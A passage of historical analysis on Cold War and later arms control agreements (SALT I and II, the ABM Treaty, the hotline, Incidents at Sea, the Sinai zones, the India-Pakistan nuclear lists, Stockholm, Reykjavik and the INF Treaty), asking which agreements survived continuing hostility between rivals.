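Linkage failed in 1969 because the American threat was weak. Withholding talks puts pressure on a rival only if the rival wants them more than you do, and by the summer Nixon needed them too. In August the Senate split 50–50 over money for Safeguard, his missile defence system, and the vice president had to break the tie. Washington had told Moscow in June that it was ready to begin, and Moscow took until October to agree. The Soviet leaders also had a strong reason not to press Hanoi, because China could then have accused them of betraying an ally.

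### Berlin as a lever

Kissinger tried to use the four occupying powers' talks on the status of Berlin, which had begun in March 1970, as leverage in SALT. Garrity and Mahan reconstruct his tactics from Nixon's secret White House recordings in *Nixon and Arms Control*. SALT had stalled because Moscow wanted to limit missile defences first, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles too. In January 1971 Kissinger privately offered Dobrynin a treaty on defences together with a freeze on new long-range land-based missiles. He assumed that the Soviets badly wanted a Berlin agreement, and he was prepared to hold it up until they made concessions on missiles, even if the delay brought down Brandt's government.

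On 20 May 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would conclude the treaty on missile defences and the freeze on offensive missiles together. When Soviet negotiators then tried to finish the treaty before discussing the freeze, Kissinger told the American ambassador in Bonn to drag out the Berlin talks. The four powers signed the Berlin agreement on 3 September. The Soviet Union promised unimpeded traffic between West Germany and West Berlin, and the Western powers confirmed that West Berlin was not part of the West German state, although it could keep its ties with West Germany.

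This was the reverse of what Nixon had said he wanted in 1969, because he was now delaying a political settlement to get limits on arms. The effect of the delay is unclear, because Dobrynin had conveyed Moscow's agreement in principle by early February, and the Soviet leaders were also watching Washington's approach to China. The Vietnam War probably pushed Nixon the other way, towards a deal. Cameron argues that the White House sped up the missile talks in late 1970 because it needed a success somewhere. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, writes in a paper for the think tank CSBA that the drain of Vietnam largely drove the SALT agreements.

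### The mining of Haiphong

At the end of March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with Soviet-supplied tanks. Nixon resumed heavy bombing of the North, and on 8 May he announced that the navy was mining its harbours, including Haiphong, where Soviet ships unloaded. He was due in Moscow for a summit two weeks later. Kissinger writes in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that these actions threatened everything his private channel with Dobrynin was meant to build.

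The Soviet government protested but received Nixon on 22 May as planned. He and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the missile agreements on 26 May. As in 1968, one superpower had used force against the other's interests shortly before a meeting on missiles, but this time the other government did not cancel.

Moscow had much more to lose in 1972 than Johnson had in 1968. The agreements were nearly finished, whereas Johnson had only a plan to talk. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, so cancelling the summit might have pushed him closer to China. The West German parliament was due to vote on Brandt's treaty with the Soviet Union on 17 May, and a new crisis could have led to its defeat. The Soviet leaders could set Vietnam aside partly because they linked SALT to Germany and China.

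### What the two agreements limited

One of the agreements, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. A launcher is a silo on land or a tube in a submarine. Each side could add submarine launchers above a basic figure only by dismantling older launchers, so its total could not rise:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
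| Submarine launchers, basic figure | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, after giving up older launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Total in either case | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The freeze thus allowed the Soviet Union 38 percent more launchers than the United States. Morgenthau's argument about ratios suggests that Washington should have refused, and Senator Henry Jackson thought so too. Nixon could accept the limits because they did not cover long-range bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, or the number of warheads on each missile. The freeze also stopped only Soviet construction, since the United States was not building launchers.

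The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, had no end date. It banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptor launchers at each. In 1974 the two countries cut this to one site each. The United States had planned as many as twelve sites for Safeguard.

Each side gave up something it could have had. The Soviet Union stopped adding silos, and the United States gave up a defence in which it was ahead, although Congress might not have paid for most of it. By that measure, these agreements mattered more than the test ban had.

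### Why ban a defence?

Gottemoeller, in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that the Soviet leaders at Glassboro were baffled by the idea that limiting defences could be good. A defence can lead the other side to build more missiles. Suppose a government wants to be sure that 100 of its warheads would reach an enemy who struck first. If it expects 30 percent of its single-warhead missiles to survive the strike, it needs about 333 missiles. If the enemy then builds a defence that can stop 200 warheads, the government needs 300 surviving missiles, which means it needs 1,000 in total, 667 more than before.

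A defence also helps an attacker more than a victim. Interceptors that can stop 200 warheads are of little use against 1,000 launched at once, but they could stop most of the 300 left after a surprise attack. A country may build them only to protect its people, but its rival may still see them as preparation to strike first. If both sides forgo defences, each can be confident that a smaller force is enough to retaliate.

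The Soviet leaders may have accepted this reasoning by 1972, or they may simply have wanted to stop a better American system. Their preference for a treaty on defences alone, which would have left their missile programme untouched, fits the second explanation well. American motives were mixed too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how the Pentagon came to favour low limits in late 1969, once it doubted that Congress would fund Safeguard. When the Soviets accepted low limits in principle and Congress seemed more generous, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The delegations spent most of a year on this before agreeing on equal numbers. Pentagon officials also made sure that the treaty allowed research on new kinds of defence and withdrawal, a right the United States used thirty years later.

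### The race moves to warheads

Edelman points out that agreements became possible in the 1970s because satellites replaced the on-site inspections that Moscow had always refused. This was a way round Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, since each side could count the other's silos and submarines from space. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried. The agreements therefore limited silos and submarines, and the competition moved to the number of warheads on each missile.

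In April 1970, each government had proposed a MIRV ban that suited itself. The American proposal would have banned flight tests, which the United States had already carried out and the Soviet Union had not, and it required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet proposal allowed tests, so that Moscow could catch up, but banned production, which neither side could check from outside the other's territory. Garrity and Mahan note that Nixon and Kissinger had already rejected the complete ban that some American officials wanted.

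The United States deployed its first MIRVs two months later, and the Soviet Union first tested its own in 1973. An American submarine with sixteen Poseidon missiles counted as sixteen launchers, but it carried 160 warheads at the usual ten per missile. By American estimates, the number of American long-range warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to about 9,200 in 1979, and the Soviet number rose from about 2,500 to 5,000.

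MIRVs also undid some of the safety that the ABM Treaty was supposed to provide. In the earlier example, destroying nearly all of the 1,000 silos took five warheads per silo. An attacker with 1,000 single-warhead missiles cannot do that even by firing all of them. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs to fire only 500 and can keep the rest in reserve. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had 308 very large missiles that could carry ten warheads each. They made up less than a fifth of the land-based launchers it was allowed, but they could carry 3,080 warheads, nearly three for every American silo. American submarines remained safe, so the Soviet Union could not have escaped retaliation. Even so, the temptation to strike first, which had worried Schelling most, grew even though the agreements had limited the number of missiles.

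The White House expected some of this. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office drew up around the time of the summit, predicted complaints that the United States would be left with a worthless defence of its silos and no reduction in the offensive threat.

### Had the powers settled Germany first?

Morgenthau could have cited SALT as evidence for his view, because the German question was close to a settlement when Nixon and Brezhnev signed. In 1970 West Germany signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland that accepted Europe's borders. Bonn would not ratify them without an agreement on Berlin, and Moscow would not put the Berlin agreement into force until Bonn ratified. The West German parliament approved the treaties nine days before SALT was signed, and they took effect together with the Berlin agreement on 3 June 1972, eight days after the signing. In December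 the two German states signed a treaty regulating their relations.

This was a settlement in practice. Moscow no longer demanded that Western troops leave Berlin, and Bonn was now willing to deal with East Germany. West Germany kept the right to seek unity by peaceful means but had stopped contesting the border.

But the missile talks did not wait for any of this. They opened less than four weeks after Brandt became chancellor. Moscow accepted low limits on missile defences in principle in the spring of 1970, before it signed the treaty with Bonn. The framework of May 1971 also came before the Berlin agreement.

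The private exchanges of 1969 support Morgenthau more strongly. In February Dobrynin gave Nixon a message from the Soviet leaders that made good relations depend on respect for "the post-war structure in Europe". According to Dobrynin's report of a July conversation, Kissinger told him that Nixon agreed it would be wrong to try to change the postwar situation there, that German unification belonged to the very distant future, and that Nixon would not challenge the Soviet position in Eastern Europe. If the report is accurate, Washington had accepted most of the Soviet position on the central dispute of the Cold War four months before SALT began. Kissinger had reason to be agreeable because he wanted Soviet help over Vietnam, and he still rejected the Soviet idea of making West Berlin a "free city". But this evidence comes from outside the arms agreements, and it concerns the dispute itself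 rather than the mood between the two governments.

Cameron argues that this could have mattered for missiles, since American governments had valued nuclear superiority largely because it helped them protect West Berlin and West Germany. Once Moscow chose to secure its position in Germany by treaty rather than by threats, Washington could more easily accept losing that superiority.

SALT is therefore weak evidence that rivals can limit their main weapons while still contesting the territory those weapons protect. It is much better evidence that they can do so while disputes elsewhere continue, since the two powers reached agreement when nothing had been settled in Vietnam or the Middle East.

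### The treaty that never came into force

When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in 1972, Jackson persuaded it to ask that any later treaty give the two sides equal numbers. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to equal numbers in November 1974, with a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. They hoped to sign a treaty, SALT II, the next year, but it was not signed until June 1979.

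Quarrels over Africa account for part of the delay. In 1975 Cuban troops with Soviet weapons helped one side win power in Angola's civil war. Kissinger still went to Moscow the following January to negotiate on missiles, and made some progress. But Ford was facing a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, and the Pentagon disliked the terms, so he set the matter aside until after the election, which he lost. In the winter of 1977–78 the Soviet Union flew weapons to Ethiopia, and thousands of Cuban soldiers fought there against Somalia. The arms negotiators kept meeting, although President Jimmy Carter's security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted Moscow to face consequences. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed linking the talks to Soviet conduct elsewhere.

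Much of the delay in SALT II came from disputes over weapons rather than over Africa. The two sides disagreed about cruise missiles and about whether a new Soviet bomber should count toward the limits. In March 1977 Carter asked for much deeper cuts than Ford had, and Moscow angrily refused. Rivalry slowed the talks mainly by making it politically risky for an American president to be seen compromising.

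Other quarrels had a stronger effect on ratification, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Nixon told Dobrynin in 1969 that trouble in Berlin would make it harder to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty through the Senate, and Carter gave a similar warning about Africa in 1978. A president who makes this argument need not link the issues himself, because senators will. SALT II was already in difficulty when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. Gottemoeller attributes the treaty's failure to the invasion, but adds that ratification was already going to be difficult because critics feared the big Soviet missiles. The treaty might have failed even without the invasion.

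The quarrels affected compliance much less. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, but both governments kept observing it. Neither had ratified SALT II, and Reagan had called it fatally flawed during his 1980 campaign. Yet both kept to its main limits through the war in Afghanistan and the worst years of the early 1980s. The Soviet Union stopped at 818 land-based MIRV missiles, two below its ceiling of 820, and in 1985 Reagan retired an American missile submarine to make room for a new one under the limits. But Moscow broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar in Siberia, and Washington accused it of developing one more new type of missile than SALT II allowed.

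Failure to ratify SALT II still mattered, because the treaty would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250 launchers and bombers. The Soviet Union had 2,504 and never made the cut of 254 that the treaty would have required. Each side was willing to refrain from building more while relations were bad, but that was easier than giving up weapons it already had.

The United States abandoned the SALT II limits when they began to obstruct its plans. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the country would no longer be bound by the treaty, citing Soviet violations, and in November the air force put cruise missiles on one more bomber than the treaty allowed. Relations were then better than they had been for years. Seven weeks earlier, Reagan had met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik, where they came close to agreeing on far larger cuts.

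## Which limited agreements kept working while the rivals stayed hostile?

Washington and Moscow had also made several smaller agreements since 1963, on emergency messages, nuclear accidents and the conduct of warships. None capped any weapon, so none could obstruct a new bomber as the SALT limits had. Some worked through the worst years of the rivalry, but one failed within four months.

### The hotline in 1967

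During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in translation. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to open a direct line between Moscow and Washington, which each had to keep in working order. Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had suggested such a line to American officials in 1958 (Simon and Simon 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). The negotiators chose a teleprinter over a telephone because a leader on the telephone might lose his temper or be mistranslated.

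The operators first used the hotline in earnest to tell Moscow that Kennedy was dead, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. They first used it in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and the Soviet premier, Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson. The Office of the Historian counts 20 messages by the time the war ended on 10 June.

Kosygin's opening message was not urgent. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leaders had drafted it before the war began, perhaps to buy time for the Arab armies. The hotline proved useful on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to the ship, so that nobody would mistake them for a raid on Egypt. Kosygin passed this on to the Egyptians and told Johnson he had.

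Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military". The two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Johnson made no threat in writing, though he moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, and assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop. Israel did stop that day. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to calm decision-making in Washington and consider the hotline a poor channel for negotiation, because messages moved faster than the diplomats could work. A Soviet intelligence officer, for example, had orders to find out over lunch how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but the leaders had finished their exchange before the lunch began.

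### October 1973

In June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. They promised not to threaten force against each other or anyone else in ways that could endanger peace, and to consult urgently if a dispute anywhere seemed to risk nuclear war. The agreement did not change their obligations to allies.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. The superpowers arranged a ceasefire on 22 October, but Israeli troops then surrounded an Egyptian army near Suez. On 23 October Brezhnev used the hotline to send a protest, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*. It arrived at 12:36 p.m. Washington time, and Nixon answered at 1:10.

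The threat that turned this into a crisis reached the White House the following evening by another route, through Ambassador Dobrynin. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev proposed that both countries send troops to Egypt and warned that if Nixon refused, Moscow would have to consider acting alone. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that "words were not making our point". Early on 25 October, Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, put American forces around the world on higher alert, according to the National Security Archive.

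Washington did not consult Moscow before the alert. Soviet leaders still found a use for the agreement, since one proposal for their reply was to cite its consultation article and demand an explanation. Brezhnev sent no troops, and Dobrynin reported that Brezhnev's answer plainly relieved Kissinger. By then the hotline was carrying practical business again. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to ask Israel to let food and medicine through to the trapped Egyptians.

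The agreement failed partly because neither side could say what would violate it. Brezhnev could describe his threat as enforcing a ceasefire that both countries had guaranteed, and Nixon could describe the alert as deterring a threat. The agreement also called for restraint in a region from which each wanted to push the other. Kissinger, who had helped design it, later thought it had done little good.

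### How much should you tell an enemy about accidents?

The two governments had signed a more practical agreement on accidents in September 1971, as a by-product of SALT. Each promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches, and to tell the other at once about any mishap with a nuclear weapon, or any unexplained signal on its warning systems, that might lead to war. Each also had to give notice before test-firing missiles beyond its own territory towards the other.

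The duty to report false alarms did not work well. In November 1979 a training program fed into American warning computers falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes. Washington did not tell Moscow, and Brezhnev sent Carter an alarmed letter after the press reported it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the signal false, and the incident did not become public until the 1990s. Each government could argue that no real danger of war had arisen, and its rival could not know that it had kept quiet. A channel for reporting AI incidents would have the same weakness. Advance notice of missile tests was much easier to sustain, because the other side would see the launch anyway. In 1988 the two governments extended the notice requirement to all their long-range missiles.

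A government can also help its rival prevent accidents, but that may mean handing over technology. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) examines when the United States has been willing to share such technology, comparing its dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and with China, Pakistan and Russia after the Cold War.

The best-known device for preventing unauthorised nuclear detonation is the permissive action link, a coded lock on the warhead. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy it. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so American officials had their own reason to want Soviet warheads locked securely.

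Helping another country lock its nuclear weapons could expose the helper's own designs. The basic idea of a lock reveals little, but a modern lock is built deep into the warhead, and explaining it fully would reveal how American warheads work and perhaps how to bypass the lock. Chinese officials asked about the technology in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration turned them down. After 2001 Washington gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its weapons but withheld its most sensitive lock designs. Pakistani officers, meanwhile, feared that an American device might contain a hidden switch. Another objection is strategic: a government that trusts its locks may be more willing to keep its weapons on alert.

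Ding's explanation depends on how complicated the technology is. A government can pass on a simple technique in a speech or a document. With a complicated one, engineers from both countries have to work side by side, because much of what they know is not written down. Governments allow this only where the scientists have built up some trust. That happened in the 1990s, when American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on securing nuclear material. A similar American programme with Chinese laboratories ended in the late 1990s after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

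Ding's argument helps explain how sharing happens, but politics also played a large part in these cases. Russia in the 1990s was poor and no longer an enemy. The clearest case of sharing with an active enemy is the 1962 speech, which required almost no sacrifice.

### Rules for warships

Through the 1960s, American and Soviet ships followed each other closely. Pilots flew practice attacks on the other side's ships, and captains bumped hulls to make each other give way. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several low passes near the aircraft carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew.

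Naval officers negotiated the remedy in two sessions of nine days each, according to Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two navies' civilian and military chiefs, John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before SALT. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, goes through the rules:

- A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision.
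- Ships must not get in the way of formations, or of carriers launching and landing aircraft.
- Crews must not practise attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with caution and must not perform aerobatics over ships.

The rules set no minimum distances, so captains still had to use judgement. Naval attachés passed complaints between the two capitals, and delegations met every year to review them. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes much of the agreement's success to the fact that naval officers rather than diplomats ran it.

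Vice Admiral Blackie Weinel, who led the American side at the opening review in 1973, told his officers not to boast, to accept that the Russians might be right, and not even to look as if they were trying to find anything out. The naval historian David Winkler quotes these instructions in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). This restraint was possible because each crew could see a breach from its own deck. The agreement therefore avoided the trade-off between transparency and security that has blocked many others.

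Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years. Relations were generally improving in those years, which may explain part of the fall. The war of October 1973 was a better test. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo finds no serious incident between them.

Relations were far worse in the spring of 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Americans complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules of the Incidents at Sea agreement eight times in April around the *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that skipping it might let Moscow claim the agreement was void. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth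 Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the meeting went ahead with fewer social events, and that the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the Americans and Japanese who were searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the harassment stopped. The Americans also responded to Soviet complaints. Navy secretary John Lehman had said earlier that year that such complaints had led his pilots to change how they flew alongside Soviet bombers.

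The Soviets were careful partly because of prestige. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued a direct relationship with the US Navy that no other Soviet service had.

The agreement covered only the high seas, according to a book review published by Air University. In February 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through waters Moscow claimed off Crimea. The two governments dealt with that dispute separately, by agreeing on a common interpretation of the law of passage in 1989.

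The annual reviews under the Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2016, Russian jets made very low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, much as Soviet pilots had done in the 1960s. Yet the two navies were still meeting in May 2021, seven years after Russia seized Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Eleven other NATO countries signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

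### Thin lines in the desert

After the October war, the Egyptian and Israeli armies each held ground on both sides of the Suez Canal. In January 1974 the two governments agreed to separate them. United Nations troops occupied a strip between the armies, and each army could keep no more than 7,000 men and 30 tanks in the zone on its side of the strip. A further agreement in September 1975 moved the Israelis back beyond the main passes through Sinai and returned Egypt's oil fields there. Each army could keep up to 8,000 men and 75 tanks in its new zone. American civilians monitored the passes with electronic sensors.

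The limits in both agreements worked without reducing anyone's army. They gave warning of an attack, because a general would first have to bring hundreds of tanks forward in full view.

Egypt did not yet recognise Israel, and Israel still held most of Sinai. The forces being limited would have decided who controlled the territory, so by Morgenthau's reasoning the limits should have been very hard to agree on before a peace treaty. Yet the limited-force zones held until the treaty was signed in March 1979, even when Israel invaded southern Lebanon in 1978. But Egypt accepted the limits in return for land, so the governments were bargaining over arms and politics together, as at Washington in 1922. The zones probably helped to bring peace by making each withdrawal less risky for Israel.

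Israel and Syria set up similar zones on the Golan Heights in May 1974. These also lasted, even while Israeli and Syrian forces fought each other in Lebanon in 1982. They broke down only in December 2024, when the Syrian government fell and Israeli troops moved into the buffer strip. Fifty years of compliance had not led to a peace treaty. President Sadat was willing to break with his allies to end Egypt's conflict with Israel, and no Syrian leader made the same choice.

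### Lists on New Year's Day

India and Pakistan agreed in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January since 1992, their diplomats have exchanged lists of those sites, including reactors and enrichment plants, with their latitude and longitude. The agreement does not provide for inspections, so neither government can be sure that the other's list is complete.

The promise had some substance, because in the years after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta.

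The two countries later fought in Kargil in 1999, came close to war in 2002 and bombed each other's territory in 2019. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir, they fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. Rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, which the Indian air force denied. The fighting ended after Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart. On 1 January 2026 the two governments exchanged their lists as usual.

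### What the survivors have in common

| Agreement | What each side gained at once | Could the other side see a breach? | Who ran it | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A quick way to explain itself | Yes | Operators, for the leaders | Both used it in 1967 and 1973 |
| Nuclear accidents (1971) | Warning of tests and mishaps | Missile tests yes, false alarms no | Military and diplomatic staffs | Both kept quiet about false alarms |
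| Incidents at Sea | Fewer collisions | Yes | Naval officers | Reviews continued after Afghanistan |
| Prevention of Nuclear War | Little | No, because the terms were vague | The leaders | Washington went on alert without consulting |
| Sinai zones | Warning of an attack, and land for Egypt | Yes | UN troops, American monitors and the two armies | Held until the peace treaty |
| India-Pakistan lists | Some safety for its nuclear sites | An attack yes, a missing site no | Diplomats | Exchange continued after the 2025 fighting |

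The agreements that lasted gave each side something it wanted immediately, and breaking them would have brought little advantage over the rival. In the repeated game described earlier, the smaller the gain from cheating, the less weight a government must give to next year for the agreement to hold. Suppose harassing the other side's ships is worth only 3.2, compared with 3 if both sides show restraint and 1 if both harass. The weight needed is then 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09, instead of 0.5. A government can be very pessimistic about the future and still find such an agreement worth keeping.

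It helped when breaches were easy to see and professionals managed the agreement, but these features do not seem to be enough. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides a river system between India and Pakistan, had both. Engineers from each country met regularly to run it, and it survived three wars. India suspended it in April 2025, the day after the killings in Kashmir. India is upstream, so suspension threatens Pakistan far more than India, which gave India a way to put pressure on Pakistan. Attacking nuclear sites would give neither country such a one-sided advantage.

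The American and Chinese navies have held regular talks on safety at sea since 1998, but Beijing cancelled them in August 2022 in protest at US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Ten years before the cancellation, Pedrozo had argued that the Soviet model would not transfer, because Moscow and Washington both wanted freedom to sail anywhere, while China objects to American surveillance ships near its coast. Beijing may see safety rules as a gain for Washington, because safer patrols are easier to continue.

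The agreements that survived did not reduce the rivalry. The hotline and the naval reviews made some dangerous moments less dangerous, but neither government softened its position on Germany, Afghanistan or anything else because of them. Most of the surviving agreements also fit Morgenthau's allowance for limited technical agreements, since they dealt with issues that would not have decided the dispute.

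Limited agreements such as India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities are awkward for Gray's claim that arms control between hostile states must fail. The two countries made that promise while Kashmir was in dispute, gave up an option that at least one of them had reason to value, and have kept the promise through several crises. Gray's defenders can fairly reply that once both countries had nuclear weapons, bombing the other's reactors would have been close to suicidal, so both soon gave up very little by keeping the promise.

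## Did arms control help end the Cold War, or did its end make arms control possible?

Between 1986 and 1991, the years in which their rivalry ended, the United States and the Soviet Union went far beyond hotlines and naval reviews. They admitted each other's inspectors, destroyed a whole class of missiles, and agreed to cut their armies in Europe and their long-range warheads.

| Date | Political events | Arms control |
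|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader | Nuclear talks reopen in Geneva |
| September 1986 | | Stockholm agreement on military exercises |
| October 1986 | | Reykjavik summit |
| November 1986 | Soviet leaders decide to leave Afghanistan within two years | |
| December 1987 | | Treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) |
| February 1988 | Gorbachev announces the withdrawal from Afghanistan | |
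| December 1988 | | Gorbachev promises to cut 500,000 troops without a treaty |
| February 1989 | The last Soviet troops leave Afghanistan | |
| June to December 1989 | Communist rule crumbles across Eastern Europe, and the Berlin Wall opens | |
| September 1990 | Treaty on German unification | |
| November 1990 | | Treaty on conventional forces in Europe |
| July 1991 | The Warsaw Pact dissolves | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) |
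| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves | |

When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, no communist government had fallen, Germany was still divided, and about 100,000 Soviet soldiers were fighting in Afghanistan. All of this had changed by the time of the two later treaties. The timing is consistent with Morgenthau's view for the later treaties and with his critics' view for the earlier ones. Whether the earlier agreements helped bring about the events of 1989 and 1990 remains in dispute.

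### Forty-two days' notice

The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, two months after NATO began deploying new American missiles in Western Europe in answer to the Soviet SS-20 and Soviet delegates walked out of the talks on such missiles. Kosaka, in *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, shows from British, French and American archives that the 35-nation conference was the only East-West arms negotiation to survive the walkout. At the opening, US Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed to restart separate talks on armies in central Europe. Kosaka concludes that the conference eased tension more than a year before Gorbachev took power.

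The conference gave the two sides a place to talk, but for two years they agreed on little. NATO wanted advance notice of exercises and the right to inspect them, while the Warsaw Pact wanted declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Most of the movement came in 1986, mainly from Moscow. In January, Gorbachev set aside a demand to include naval activity, and Soviet negotiators then accepted yearly calendars of exercises (Los Angeles Times, 1986). That August, the Soviets still wanted governments to announce only exercises of more than 18,000 soldiers, and the West wanted a threshold of 6,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*. The two sides settled on 13,000.

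The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) sets out rules for military exercises in Europe as far east as the Urals. (The OSCE later grew out of the wider talks.) Governments had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They could not hold one with more than 75,000 troops unless they announced it more than a year ahead. Soviet commanders had used exercises as cover before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, and these rules made that harder to repeat.

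Any member that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other government could not refuse. It had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours. They had 48 hours to inspect from the ground or the air, but could not enter military installations, ships or vehicles. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year.

The Stockholm agreement limited no weapons, and Morgenthau could have called it technical, but it broke with decades of Soviet policy. According to Hotta (2021), Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator at Stockholm pushed through the decision to accept inspection despite opposition from the KGB and the military. Lundin, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, reports that the armed forces of several countries, not just the Soviet Union, strongly resisted inspection.

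### The weekend in Reykjavik

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces the plan to the Soviet General Staff rather than to Gorbachev's reformers. The officers who drafted it thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. If they accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its larger armies and NATO would lose the weapons that offset them.

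Reagan took the proposal seriously, but almost every allied government opposed it. Kissinger raised the same objection with Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, when he visited Moscow with a group of prominent Americans in February 1987. The objection is another form of Morgenthau's ratio problem. Without nuclear weapons, the balance of tanks and soldiers would decide which side was stronger, and that balance depended on who controlled central Europe.

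At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons and agreed on more practical limits. Each side would cut its long-range forces to 1,600 missiles and bombers with 6,000 warheads. Each would keep only 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, none of them in Europe, and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection in principle, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021).

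Gorbachev had tied all of this into one package, which also required Reagan to confine his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they signed nothing. The summit therefore failed over a weapons programme rather than over the two countries' unsettled political disputes.

Gorbachev untied the package four months later. Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest advisers, had written to him that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that Moscow needed a quick treaty on European missiles to get one on long-range weapons before Reagan left office. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the change the next day.

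### Down to zero

The INF Treaty of 8 December 1987 banned all American and Soviet missiles launched from the ground with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear warheads or not. The two countries had three years from June 1988 to destroy them:

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
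| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The gap in warheads was even wider, because each SS-20 carried three warheads and each American missile carried one.

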